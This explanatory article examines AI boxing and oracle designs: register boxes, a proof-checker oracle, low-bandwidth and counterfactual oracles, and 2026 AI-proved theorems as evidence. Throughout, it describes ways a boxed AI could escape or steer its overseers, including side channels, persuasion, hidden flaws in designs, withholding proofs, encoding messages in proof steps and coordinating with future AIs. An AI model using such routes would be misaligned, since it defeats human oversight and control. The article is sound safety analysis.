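# Using an isolated superintelligence only for its output: usefulness, containment and whether its goals still matter

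## The proposal and the objection to it

AI boxing is a proposal for using a very capable artificial intelligence without giving it any means of acting on the world. It runs on an isolated computer, with no network connection and no control over machinery, and people take from it only the answers they asked for. Most interest in the idea concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans and human organisations at nearly all intellectual tasks. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could do enormous damage, and nobody has a reliable method for giving it the right ones. Isolating it seems to offer a way round that problem.

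Critics object that isolation strict enough to be safe would block all useful output. They add that any useful output would let the superintelligence affect the world again, so its goals would matter as much as ever.

In this debate, a box is an isolated computer system whose only intended effect on the world is the output that people take from it. That output leaves through the output channel, whose size is the number of different messages it can carry. A side channel is an unintended route out, such as the timing of an answer or the machine's electromagnetic emissions. The supervisor is the person who asks the questions and copies out the answers. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, whereas an agent chooses actions in the world to reach a goal, usually with tools such as a browser. An oracle can run outside a box, and a boxed AI that only answers questions may still be an agent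 that would act in the world if it could.

### An answer in a register

The simplest version of the proposal comes from the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), a post in which Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, asked for help defining an AI that leaves the world roughly as it would have been without it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a well-insulated box containing one register, a small fixed block of memory. The supervisor states a task, and the AI works on it for thirty minutes and writes its answer into the register. A built-in mechanism then destroys everything else in the box, and at the end of the hour the supervisor takes the register out and reads it.

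Much of the proposal's protection comes from the order of events, because the AI no longer exists by the time anyone reads its answer. It therefore cannot bargain, watch how the reader reacts, or follow a first message with a better one. It could still leave instructions for building another AI like itself, if they fit in the answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of boxing, doubted that the box was as sealed as it seemed. He argued that physical systems are so sensitive to small changes that the firing of a few transistors eventually changes the weather, and that an AI might exploit its emissions or the timing of its display. Christiano replied that such an effect is harmless if it is chaotic, because an AI cannot aim its stray electrons without predicting what they will do. Similarly, whatever a person does today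 changes the exact course of tomorrow's coin flip but leaves the odds even.

That seems right about stray effects in general, but it does not cover a signal that somebody outside could decode. Suppose a machine may answer only yes or no, but can choose which second of an hour to give its answer. It can then send 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 different messages, which is nearly 13 bits instead of one. Shielding and a fixed reading time are ordinary engineering and deal with much of this.

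The set-up confines the AI's deliberate influence to whatever it can fit in the register, but Christiano very much doubted that anyone could stop the AI from choosing a malicious answer. In the discussion of *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he also granted that good hardware containment would achieve about the same in simple cases, and that the open question was what people could safely do with such a limited machine.

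### How much fits in a few bytes

Even a register of a few bytes lets the AI choose among a very large number of messages. A channel of *n* bits allows 2ⁿ possible messages, so a 100-byte answer, which is 800 bits, is one of 2⁸⁰⁰, or about 6.7 × 10²⁴⁰. That is more than the cube of the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, which is around 10⁸⁰.

In English text, 100 bytes is about seventeen words, which is enough for an order, a name or the address of a web page. Denser encodings can fit more into the same space. For example, there are twenty standard amino acids, so each position in a protein takes about 4.3 bits to specify, and 100 bytes can specify any protein of 185 amino acids, which is longer than human insulin at 51. Splitting the answer into eight hundred one-bit answers does not reduce the number of possible combinations if the same AI persists between questions.

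The count measures the AI's freedom of choice, not the harm it can do. Nearly all of those 10²⁴⁰ strings are gibberish, yet even a single bit can matter a great deal. One participant in the discussion imagined asking an oracle whether a certain computer program ever halts, where the program halts only if some theorem is true. The oracle answers yes. The theorem turns out to be the missing step in a piece of applied physics, which leads to a new source of energy and changes the course of the economy. An AI able to foresee all this would be choosing between futures with one word. A refusal to answer would also give the researchers information.

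A smaller output channel leaves the AI less room to tailor a message to its reader. But no limit on the number of bytes guarantees that the AI's influence will be negligible, because the effect depends on the question and on what people do with the reply.

### "Safe but useless"

Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment written largely by Yudkowsky, calls the general form of this objection *Safe but useless*. It applies to any safety measure that developers must enforce so strictly that the AI is no longer worth running. The article uses safety scissors as an example. If they are just sharp enough to cut paper, they can still hurt someone who tries hard enough. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them safer, but then they no longer cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that answers the objection only if somebody can name something very useful that people can do by cutting clay.

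The philosopher David Chalmers had already argued in 2010 that perfect containment would be pointless. He considered a "leakproof singularity", in which researchers create AI inside a simulated world that nothing can leave and study it there before deciding whether to release it. For the AI to be of any use or interest, it must have some effect on the people studying it. At a minimum they must observe it, which already lets information out. Its makers therefore learn nothing from a system that stays leakproof, like the supervisor in the register version who never reads the register.

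Chalmers added that people would control any further leakage, so a superintelligence that understood them could behave in ways that made them want to release it, even if it never addressed them and only knew that they were watching. He therefore insisted that information about humans should not leak *in*, either through texts or through revealing details of the simulated world's design. He thought confining a full superintelligence was almost certainly hopeless, but he still favoured simulated worlds for the early stages because he considered them safer than giving an AI a body.

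The first part of Chalmers's argument is nearly conclusive, but it shows only that a box with no output at all cannot be useful. It leaves open whether some small, well-chosen output might be both harmless and valuable. The scissors argument depends on the larger claim that no such output exists. That claim is unproven, and the evidence for it is that people have looked for such an output and not found one. Arbital's *Boxed AI* describes the difficulty as a search for a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate its operators, but which carries information relevant enough to change the course of larger events. Such a channel may exist even though nobody has found one yet.

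### Safer than the alternative

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gave the longest early defence of oracles, concluding that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, goes further and calls oracles strictly safer than general AIs, but it also says that boxing alone is not enough reason to call a superintelligence safe.

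An oracle should be safer than an unrestricted AI, which can also send text to people and so has every harmful option an oracle has, plus many more. As the companion paper puts it, taking away the AI's access to factories is a definite achievement. But this comparison assumes that people behave the same way in both cases. Developers who trust their box may build a more powerful AI than they would otherwise have dared, or check its answers less carefully, which would undo some of the safety the box provides.

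The answer can still do harm in two ways. It can change what the reader believes or wants. For example, the register might hold a moving argument that the AI deserved better, which persuades the supervisor to rebuild it with a network connection. The answer can also affect the world through a reader who carries it out. A manufacturer might build a cheap battery from a design in the register, unaware of a flaw that no engineer could have spotted. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* treats persuasion as the oracle's most dangerous tool and calls the hidden flaws "poison pills". It also describes a slower danger, that an economy could come to depend on the oracle so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off.

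A precaution against one route may do nothing about the other. If no human reads the output, nobody can fall for its arguments, but a factory can still execute a file it contains. A design that engineers have tested to destruction may be quite safe to build, but the superintelligence could still manipulate them through the covering note.

### Friendly, obedient or merely limited

Whether the AI's goals still matter depends on which goals are in question. An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its makers intended, but its makers might have intended any of several things, some much harder to achieve than others.

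Friendliness means having goals whose pursuit is good for people even when nobody is supervising. For example, if someone asks a friendly AI for the cheapest possible pesticide and it foresees that this pesticide would poison wells, it proposes a different one, even though the request didn't mention wells.

Obedience means doing what the supervisor intends, whatever the AI would otherwise prefer. If a general asks an obedient AI to design a nerve agent, it does so even if it would rather not. Such an AI is safe with a good and careful supervisor, but other supervisors could use it as a weapon.

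A limited goal is one that the AI can fully meet inside the box or within a short period, so it gains nothing from influencing the outside world. Armstrong's *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) describes an AI that builds one paperclip inside a box, an hour before an antimatter bomb destroys the contents. An AI that wants only this has no use for money, allies or an internet connection, even if it doesn't care about people at all.

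Armstrong hoped that a limit of this kind would make the rest of the AI's motives unimportant. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the AI values paperclips only up to a thousand and is penalized for every difference its existence makes to the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) later developed the idea in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* as a way to keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even when its goal is dangerous.

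Yudkowsky thought the penalty would backfire, because an AI that must keep the world on its original course has a reason to seize control of the world to hold it there, using nanotechnology if necessary. Christiano replied that if the goal is worth at most 1 and the AI can always do nothing, any plan with a penalty above 1 is worse than doing nothing. A good measure of impact would assign at least that large a penalty to deploying nanotechnology worldwide. This reply works if someone can specify such a measure, but Christiano doubted that anyone could do so for an AI doing generally useful work.

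Even "care about nothing after the next hour" is hard to define precisely. The companion paper calls space and time the biggest challenge in controlling an oracle by rules, because an AI that can reinterpret what counts as an hour has no deadline. The rules must also specify whether "the AI" means only the original or also includes copies, slightly altered copies, and different code that behaves the same way.

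This partly weakens another argument in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Libertarians, communists and Kantians would each build different values into an autonomous AI, but they would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper infers that a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier to make, because its goal takes much less description. But people can agree on a short description without knowing how to make a machine conform to it. Their agreement is still useful because it removes a political dispute, though the technical problem remains.

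The oracle also has a specific goal, and that goal affects whether its output is safe. An AI that wants only a correct answer in the register by the end of the half hour has no motive to slip in a poison pill. If it wants something to happen next week, it does have a motive, and it can use the register to act on it, since its last message survives when the computer is shredded.

### Useful for what?

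"Useless" is the vaguer half of the objection. A boxed AI might be commercially valuable if its answers earn its owners a billion dollars on the stock market, or scientifically valuable if it proves the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Arbital's *Pivotal act* lists both, along with a cure for cancer, as things that do not count as pivotal acts.

The use that counts is a pivotal act, one large enough to remove, for a long time, the danger that someone else builds a catastrophic AI. Arbital defines a pivotal act as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Its candidates include an AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, and one that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they can work on alignment for centuries while a few days or weeks pass for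 everyone else. The bar is this high because research elsewhere continues. Arbital compares the situation to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. The dealing goes on until an ace appears, however many harmless cards come up first. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be welcome but not pivotal.

The AI has to be very useful, but its goals only have to meet a fairly low standard. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky asks for an AI that carries out some pivotal feat of engineering without killing nearly everyone. Obedience on that one task would be enough, and he does not require perfect alignment with human values.

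A commenter under *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the standard artificially divides a continuous range of actions and pushes people towards heroic schemes, when safety in complex systems mostly improves in other ways. The objection is especially strong for boxing, because a sealed AI that steadily gave alignment researchers correct results would be making the kind of contribution that Arbital does not count as pivotal, one input among many to a large pool. Whether such inputs could add up to enough is a question of fact that can't be settled by the definition of a pivotal act. A company can justify boxing its strongest model without a pivotal act, but someone who offers boxing as the answer to the danger from superintelligence needs either a pivotal act or a reason to think that smaller gains will arrive in time.

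## One bit from a proof checker

Yudkowsky himself described a box that he thought might be safe, in an Arbital dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an oracle, and Bob, who keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and limits its answers to a few bits. She proposes to ask it which of two policies would better get humanity out of danger from AI. Bob replies that a hostile AI could name whichever policy leads to more hostile AIs. Alice then gives up on advice and asks only for proofs. Bob agrees that this system might work, but objects that it is now useless.

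Alice's final design is the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. People choose a theorem and write it in formal language before the AI starts. The AI looks for a proof and passes what it finds to a verifier, a simple, trusted program that checks an output against a fixed standard before anyone sees it. At a preset time, the verifier emits 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys everything else, including the proof.

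### Why people can trust a 1

A formal proof is a finite list of statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can check the proof by comparing each statement with the axioms and rules, without understanding the subject.

If the theorem has no proof in ZF, no string will pass the check, however intelligent the AI is and whatever it wants. The AI can get a 1 only by submitting a real proof, so people who see a 1 know that the theorem is provable, even if they know nothing about the AI's goals.

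This depends on the verifier. The AI writes the proof, so it chooses the verifier's input, and a carefully built input can make badly written software do almost anything. A bug might let a false proof through, or let the AI take over the verifier and send its own messages. In *Relevant limited AI*, a companion article to the dialogue, the verifier runs in a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and the AI does not know its exact code. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, warned that a larger AI system could exploit flaws in mathematical software to manipulate its user. They wanted researchers to make such software robust while it is still an ordinary tool. This is unusually practical for proof checkers, because the part that must be correct can be small enough for a person to read in full.

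People must also trust that ZF's axioms don't contradict one another, though few mathematicians worry that they do. If they did, every statement would have a proof, and a 1 would be no evidence that a statement is true.

### What a 0 can hide

People learn much less from a 0. The theorem may be false, or it may be true but either too hard for the AI to prove or unprovable from the usual axioms. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson built an explicit example of the last case, a simple idealised computer with 7,910 internal states. It presumably runs for ever, but if the axioms are consistent, nobody can prove from them that it does.

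The AI may also have found a proof and withheld it. Whether to submit a proof is the only decision this setup leaves to the AI. Across a hundred questions, that gives it at most a hundred bits of influence, but those bits may affect important decisions. Suppose researchers have ten designs for a new AI, each with a theorem about its safety, and they plan to build whichever design gets a 1. If all ten theorems have proofs, the AI can choose the design by withholding nine of them. The researchers then learn that one theorem is true, and they build the design the AI preferred.

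An AI that cares about what happens after thermite destroys it still has a motive to influence the future, as with the register. Alice and Bob disagree about whether it could also coordinate with future AIs that it will never meet, which Bob thinks is possible. Two AIs that reason alike might each work out that the other would favour its own kind, and act on this without communicating. Whether real systems would do so is an open question, but the danger does not depend on it.

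The design therefore depends very little on the AI's goals. An AI that never submits a proof is safe but produces only zeros, so a useful one must want the verifier to emit a 1. That limited goal is enough, and the AI doesn't have to be friendly or obedient.

### Bob's case for "useless"

Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable. When Bob asks how that would save the world, she says the box could advance mathematics in general, perhaps beyond what humans would manage in two hundred years. Bob replies that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spend most of their effort thinking up theorems. They very rarely know exactly which theorem they want but not whether it holds, and when that happens, the uncertainty lasts about a week. If they had owned the box from the beginning, he says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own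 would be ahead by only a week or a month.

So Alice lets the AI suggest theorems too. It might, for example, outline a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors which keep its goals, and prove something about the design. Bob worries that the AI will choose an outline that contains a deadly trick, such as a way of making decisions that leaves the finished system open to blackmail. The proof could be valid but concern some other property. By letting the AI choose the theorem, Alice has given it back a rich output channel.

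Bob's evidence comes from one small institute whose questions mostly lacked precise definitions, and he concedes that other fields would gain far more. But he judges usefulness by whether it enables a pivotal act, and by that standard his claim is hard to answer. According to *Relevant limited AI*, nobody has stated a plan that could save the world using only a superhuman ability to tell which theorems ZF can prove. The article also rejects the proposal that humanity build only provability oracles, because people cannot coordinate on that indefinitely.

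"Useless" is too strong by any lower standard. For example, the theorem could be that a fast method exists for factoring large numbers, a problem whose difficulty protects much of the world's encrypted traffic. If the proof checker returned a 1, banks and governments would hurry to replace their encryption, even though nobody outside the box would have the method.

### Getting a longer answer out

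In a later reply to *AGI Ruin*, someone proposed using such a box for a pivotal act, and a commenter raised a similar objection. If the theorem is that some nanotechnological device can meet a specification, an output of 1 means the device is possible, but designing it may still be extremely hard. The proposer answered that people can recover the design through yes/no questions.

Suppose a problem's solutions are strings of 1,000 bits, such as very short programs that must meet a formal specification, and a computer can quickly check any given string. Nobody can try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings (about 10³⁰¹), so people instead ask whether any solution begins with 0. If one does, the AI proves it by giving the verifier a complete solution, which the verifier checks and discards before emitting 1. People write down the 0 and ask whether a solution begins with 00. If the verifier emits 0, they ask about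 01 instead. Each bit takes at most two questions, so they have a full solution after at most 2,000 questions.

The finished string is a solution, but the problem may have others. Suppose a three-bit problem has the solutions 010, 011 and 110, and the AI wants people to use 110.

| Question | True answer | What the AI does | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a solution begin with 0? | Yes | Withholds the proof | 0 |
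| Does a solution begin with 1? | Yes | Submits 110 | 1 |
| Does a solution begin with 10? | No | Has no proof to give | 0 |
| Does a solution begin with 11? | Yes | Submits 110 | 1 |
| Is 110 a solution? | Yes | Submits 110 | 1 |

Even though every 1 from the checker is correct, the AI can still influence the outcome. If the 1,000-bit problem has 2⁴⁰ solutions, about a trillion, the AI has as much freedom in choosing one as it would in writing forty bits. It could look for a program that meets the specification and also does something harmful.

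### Leaving the AI no choice

People can remove this freedom by asking for the lexicographically first solution, the one that comes first in dictionary order. In the small example, that solution is 010, and the AI cannot substitute 110 because only one answer is now correct.

But people then need proof of a "no" as well as a "yes". To accept that the first solution begins with 01, they must know that none begins with 00. In the 1,000-bit problem, that is a claim about 2⁹⁹⁸ strings, which the AI cannot prove with a single example. People also cannot take its silence as a "no", because it could cheat by staying silent when such a solution exists.

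Interactive proofs offer a way to check such claims. A powerful but untrusted prover answers unpredictable challenges from a much weaker verifier. For example, a colour-blind man holds two balls, and a friend claims that they are different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them according to a coin toss, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can answer correctly every time, but if the balls are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Greater intelligence would not improve those odds, because she cannot see the coin.

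The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that this method works for every yes/no question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. ("Reasonable" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.) These questions include whether any solution begins with 00 and who wins many board games on very large boards. To check the answers, the verifier needs private random numbers and a reasonable amount of time. It has a small chance of accepting a false claim, which extra rounds can make as small as people like.

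With this tool, people can demand a proved "yes" or a proved "no" for each bit and stop if they get neither. The AI can still decide when to stop cooperating. If there are a thousand questions, it can quit before any one of them or answer them all, which gives it 1,001 options, or about ten bits. People could reduce this further by having the verifier process all the questions inside the box and release either the complete string of answers or nothing. The AI would then control only whether the thousand bits came out, which is a one-bit choice.

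The proposer still thought that withholding answers might make the proposal fail. Over many problems, an AI can steer people towards a plan of its own by choosing which questions to answer. People could fix all the questions in advance, but then they would need to know how to carry out a pivotal act before asking anything. They could also run different AIs on problems of varying difficulty and look for one that fails suspiciously often, but this works only if they can judge how hard the problems are.

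The standard protocol for proving that no solution exists requires the prover to add up a quantity over every candidate string, and even a superintelligence could not work through 2⁹⁹⁸ of them one by one. It would need a shortcut, which some problems have and others may not. A well-structured problem might have an ordinary short proof that no earlier solution exists, and a plain proof checker would then be enough.

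Even a solution that the AI had no part in choosing may turn out badly, though only by accident. Someone must also first express the problem in mathematics. The proposer considered finding proofs, writing software to a specification and breaking codes clearly possible but not pivotal. Designing nanotechnology would be pivotal, if anyone could write the specification. Bob similarly complained that people seldom know which theorem to ask for.

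### What verified proofs were worth in 2026

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. None of these systems ran in a box like Yudkowsky's, and their developers could read whole proofs. The results are therefore evidence about the value of verified mathematics, but they provide little evidence about containment.

Much of the checking relied on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, along with a version in Lean. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722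 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Alice's own example. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

The Riemann proof has had the most thorough public check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified its 17 million lines of Lean within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved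 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers ran on an inert export in case the source files contained malicious code. A provability oracle would need much the same precautions.

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October manuscripts had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, as Mint reported in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A company representative cited in Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* said about half were published without full verification. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty argument, but it would also have output 0 for every correct result that the model had not managed to formalize.

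The same release suggests that an AI could easily withhold a proof without being noticed. Even if each family settled a separate problem, about nine in ten of the problems posed led to no published result. A supervisor who saw only zeros and ones would struggle to notice a few deliberate failures among so many that were apparently honest.

For the Riemann Hypothesis, a lone 1 would have had some value, because many mathematicians had proved results that assume the hypothesis is true, and a proof puts those results on firm ground. But a proof has no immediate practical applications, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted, and most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao had said that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection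 between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The thermite would have destroyed any new mathematics or connection the proof contained.

The nearest real case to receiving only a 1 from a proof checker is a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI announced in October that a model had put the theory on a firm mathematical footing. In November, a committee of five physicists confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code proved the intended statement. The readable 1,147-page proof remained unpublished, and the committee did not claim to understand it fully. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the physicist Edward Witten called the result a "very important milestone" but doubted that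 it would change how physicists work. Physicists had trusted the theory for decades because its predictions were so accurate.

Bob's forecast has held up fairly well. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050, so parts of mathematics may have jumped ahead by decades. None of these theorems amounts to a pivotal act. Yudkowsky did find the Riemann proof alarming, and Understanding AI quoted him calling it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He was concerned about what the proof revealed about the AI's abilities, which a single 1 from the proof checker would also have revealed. The interactive-proof proposal contains a related warning that news of a working oracle would probably attract more investment in AI.

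Releasing the proof along with the bit would make the box far more useful to mathematicians, but it would also give the AI room to hide a message. The Riemann code is roughly 239 million bytes, or 1.9 billion bits, and the rules of logic fix only some of those bits because any theorem has many valid proofs. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) found that 40% of OpenAI's AI-written proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, against 13% in Lean's main human-written library. An AI could encode a message in its choice of such unnecessary steps, and the proof would still pass. Aryal's measurements don't suggest that any of these proofs contains a message.

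### Proving the wrong thing

A verified proof shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement matches what people meant. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because nobody specified that the output must contain the original items.

The Navier–Stokes results show how much can depend on a theorem's wording. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's theorem as a result about the forced problem, in which something pushes on the fluid from outside. The official prize problem allows such a force, but someone who wants to know whether a fluid can break down without one needs a different theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, Alpöge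 and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed to have proved that one in November, but had not yet released a numerical certificate on which their proof depends. A box would give the same 1 for either theorem, so the supervisor would have to know which one they had asked about.

A Lean proof may also differ from the written argument published beside it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a faulty proof, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. It repaired the mistake and returned a correct proof. They found larger mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper claims to control a function using four additional derivatives of the input, but the Lean code needs five, so it proves something weaker. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s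 approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

This second kind of mismatch would not affect a provability oracle, since nobody outside the box reads the argument, but a badly chosen statement would. Experts in Lean and number theory had already carefully examined a formal definition of the Riemann Hypothesis. No comparable definition exists for "this AI will not harm people", and the supervisor would have to write one before the AI could start looking for a proof.

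## Oracles with few possible answers, or rewarded only for unread answers

Proof checkers can't confirm the answers to most questions people would like to ask a superintelligence, such as which research project will succeed or what a share will cost in three months, so people have to act on those answers before anyone can check them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed two ways to make such answers safer. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a short list that people approved beforehand. A counterfactual oracle may write an answer of any length, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads that answer.

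### An oracle that wants to escape

Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume a worst-case oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent, cares only about its reward, and gets the largest possible reward by escaping from its box. They also assume that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its release, perhaps by tricking or blackmailing the supervisor. The oracle can answer a question with any of the ordinary outputs o₁, o₂, …, oₙ or with the escape output e, and an intelligent oracle will always choose e.

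They chose this model because nobody knows how powerful AI will become or how easily it could manipulate people, and a design that works in the hardest case should also work in easier ones. But the model optimistically assumes that the oracle can affect the outside world only through its answers, and that the designers can decide what earns it a reward.

Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer, as in Christiano's register version, removes its reason to manipulate the reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this also removes its reason to answer correctly, because nothing it writes can affect its reward. They wanted an oracle that had a reason to be accurate but didn't benefit from manipulating its reader.

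### Choosing from eight answers

Suppose a foundation has eight proposals for AI safety research. It numbers them from 1 to 8 and lets the oracle reply only with one of those numbers, so the answer carries three bits. The oracle can't add an explanation or a plea. Before switching it on, people can read all eight possible messages and decide what they would do in response to each.

The foundation still has to reward good answers. If it funded only the oracle's choice, it would have nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a second project, chosen at random from the list. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong describes a simple version in which the oracle gets its reward if, after a year, judges think its project did better than the random one.

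Imagine that the judges would rank the eight projects from best to worst. The best project beats all seven possible rivals, so naming it earns a reward of 1 for certain. The fourth-best beats four of the seven, so naming it earns 1 about 57% of the time, and the worst project never wins. In general, a project ranked *r* on a list of |L| projects has an expected reward of

(|L| − r) / (|L| − 1).

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same formula to reward an oracle for picking the best-performing share on a stock exchange.

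The judges don't have to define success in advance, because a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what they will like. People can therefore ask for things they would recognise but can't describe. But the oracle is rewarded for naming the project that will impress the judges, which might be one that produces exciting but false results.

The worst a hostile oracle can do is steer the foundation to the most harmful project on the list. This limits the damage only if all eight projects are safe to carry out as well as to read about. If project 7 would end in the release of a dangerous AI, the oracle could cause that release by answering "7". A commenter under *Contest* described a related problem. If an unfriendly AI is about to arise and one of the listed actions would stop it, the oracle might recommend a different action, because the unfriendly AI could later give it the maximum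 reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing anything shorter. Nobody knows that length, so a list of possible answers that people have read in full is much easier to judge.

The best questions for this design are therefore ones where a good answer would be very useful and a bad one would do little harm. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong gave the low-bandwidth prize jointly to two such ideas. William_S proposed using the oracle to criticise plans. For example, researchers with a plan for building a safe AI could list a hundred possible weaknesses, let the oracle pick one, and spend a month studying both that weakness and another chosen at random. They would lose a month if the oracle's pick was misleading, but a good pick might expose a fatal mistake. Wei Dai proposed having the oracle predict crime. A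 misleading prediction could lead the police to search an innocent person's home.

### A thousand small answers

An answer chosen from a list of eight carries three bits, so 1,000 such answers carry 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, enough for about sixty words of English. Even if each answer were safe alone, the series could contain a message, or gradually push a research field towards something its funders would never have approved at the start.

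Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require an episodic reward, meaning the oracle tries to maximize only the reward for its current answer. If it instead maximized its total reward over 1,000 questions, it might give a few poor answers early on to help it escape later.

Using a new oracle for each question can still be unsafe. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, or 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they can check the first half and reward the first oracle before starting the second, Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle does best by supplying half of a dangerous message, because reading the whole message would release them both.

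This restricts the design to questions that people can split into small parts and check one part at a time. In the funding example, each check takes a year, so asking 1,000 questions in sequence would take 1,000 years. The foundation could ask them in parallel, but it would then lose the protection of settling each answer before asking the next question.

### Whether yes/no answers can steer events

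Critics of oracles sometimes argue that even a machine that can only answer yes or no could take over the world, because any plan can be written as a finite string of bits. In their scenario, the oracle answers honestly until people trust it completely. It then spells out its own plan, one answer at a time, and people carry it out without understanding where it leads. If an answer arouses suspicion, the oracle goes back to honest answers and tries again later.

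The point about encoding is correct, but people don't normally ask for the bits of a program. Nobody would combine the answers to "Is this bridge safe?" and "Will it rain in Lagos on Tuesday?" and run them as code. A malicious user might still ask for a harmful program bit by bit, using the same kind of questions as the proof-checker proposal. Limiting the answers protects against this only if someone also controls the questions.

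An oracle can also steer people without encoding a message in its answers, if those answers determine what people ask and do next. When each yes/no answer leads to a different follow-up question, twenty answers can lead to about a million different outcomes, most of which people may never have considered. Fixing the questions in advance stops the oracle from influencing which questions come later, but it can still influence the combination of decisions people make.

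An oracle that needs to stay trusted has less freedom than the number of possible answers suggests. If people can check 990 of 1,000 answers, and would stop listening after one lie, the oracle can choose freely only among the other ten. But people often need an oracle most for the answers they can't check.

One possible reply is that a few bits can have only a small effect. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a similar result for control systems such as thermostats. For each bit that a controller learns about a system, it can reduce the uncertainty in the system's state by at most one bit more than it could with no information about the system. Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, use this result to argue for restricting what a boxed AI learns about the world. They also discuss a counterexample by the researcher John Wentworth,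 in which a short password unlocks a long message. They respond that the password helps only someone who can go on to use it, and they would deny a boxed AI that opportunity.

But people who consult an oracle can act on its answers, so the counterexample applies to them. For example, a single "yes" can lead them to carry out a plan they spent ten years preparing.

The argument is therefore strong against a trusted oracle that remembers its earlier answers, cares about the distant future and will be asked an open-ended series of questions. It is much weaker against an oracle that answers one yes-or-no question and cares only about that answer, if people have already decided how to respond to each answer and would accept either result.

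### Forecasts that make themselves true

People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before they judge it, and for some questions reading the answer changes which answer is right. Suppose a widely trusted oracle is asked to forecast what a company's share price will be in three months. If it gives no forecast, or an unremarkable forecast of 100, the price will be either 90 or 110, with equal odds. If it forecasts 0, lenders demand their money back, the company collapses, and its shares are worth exactly 0.

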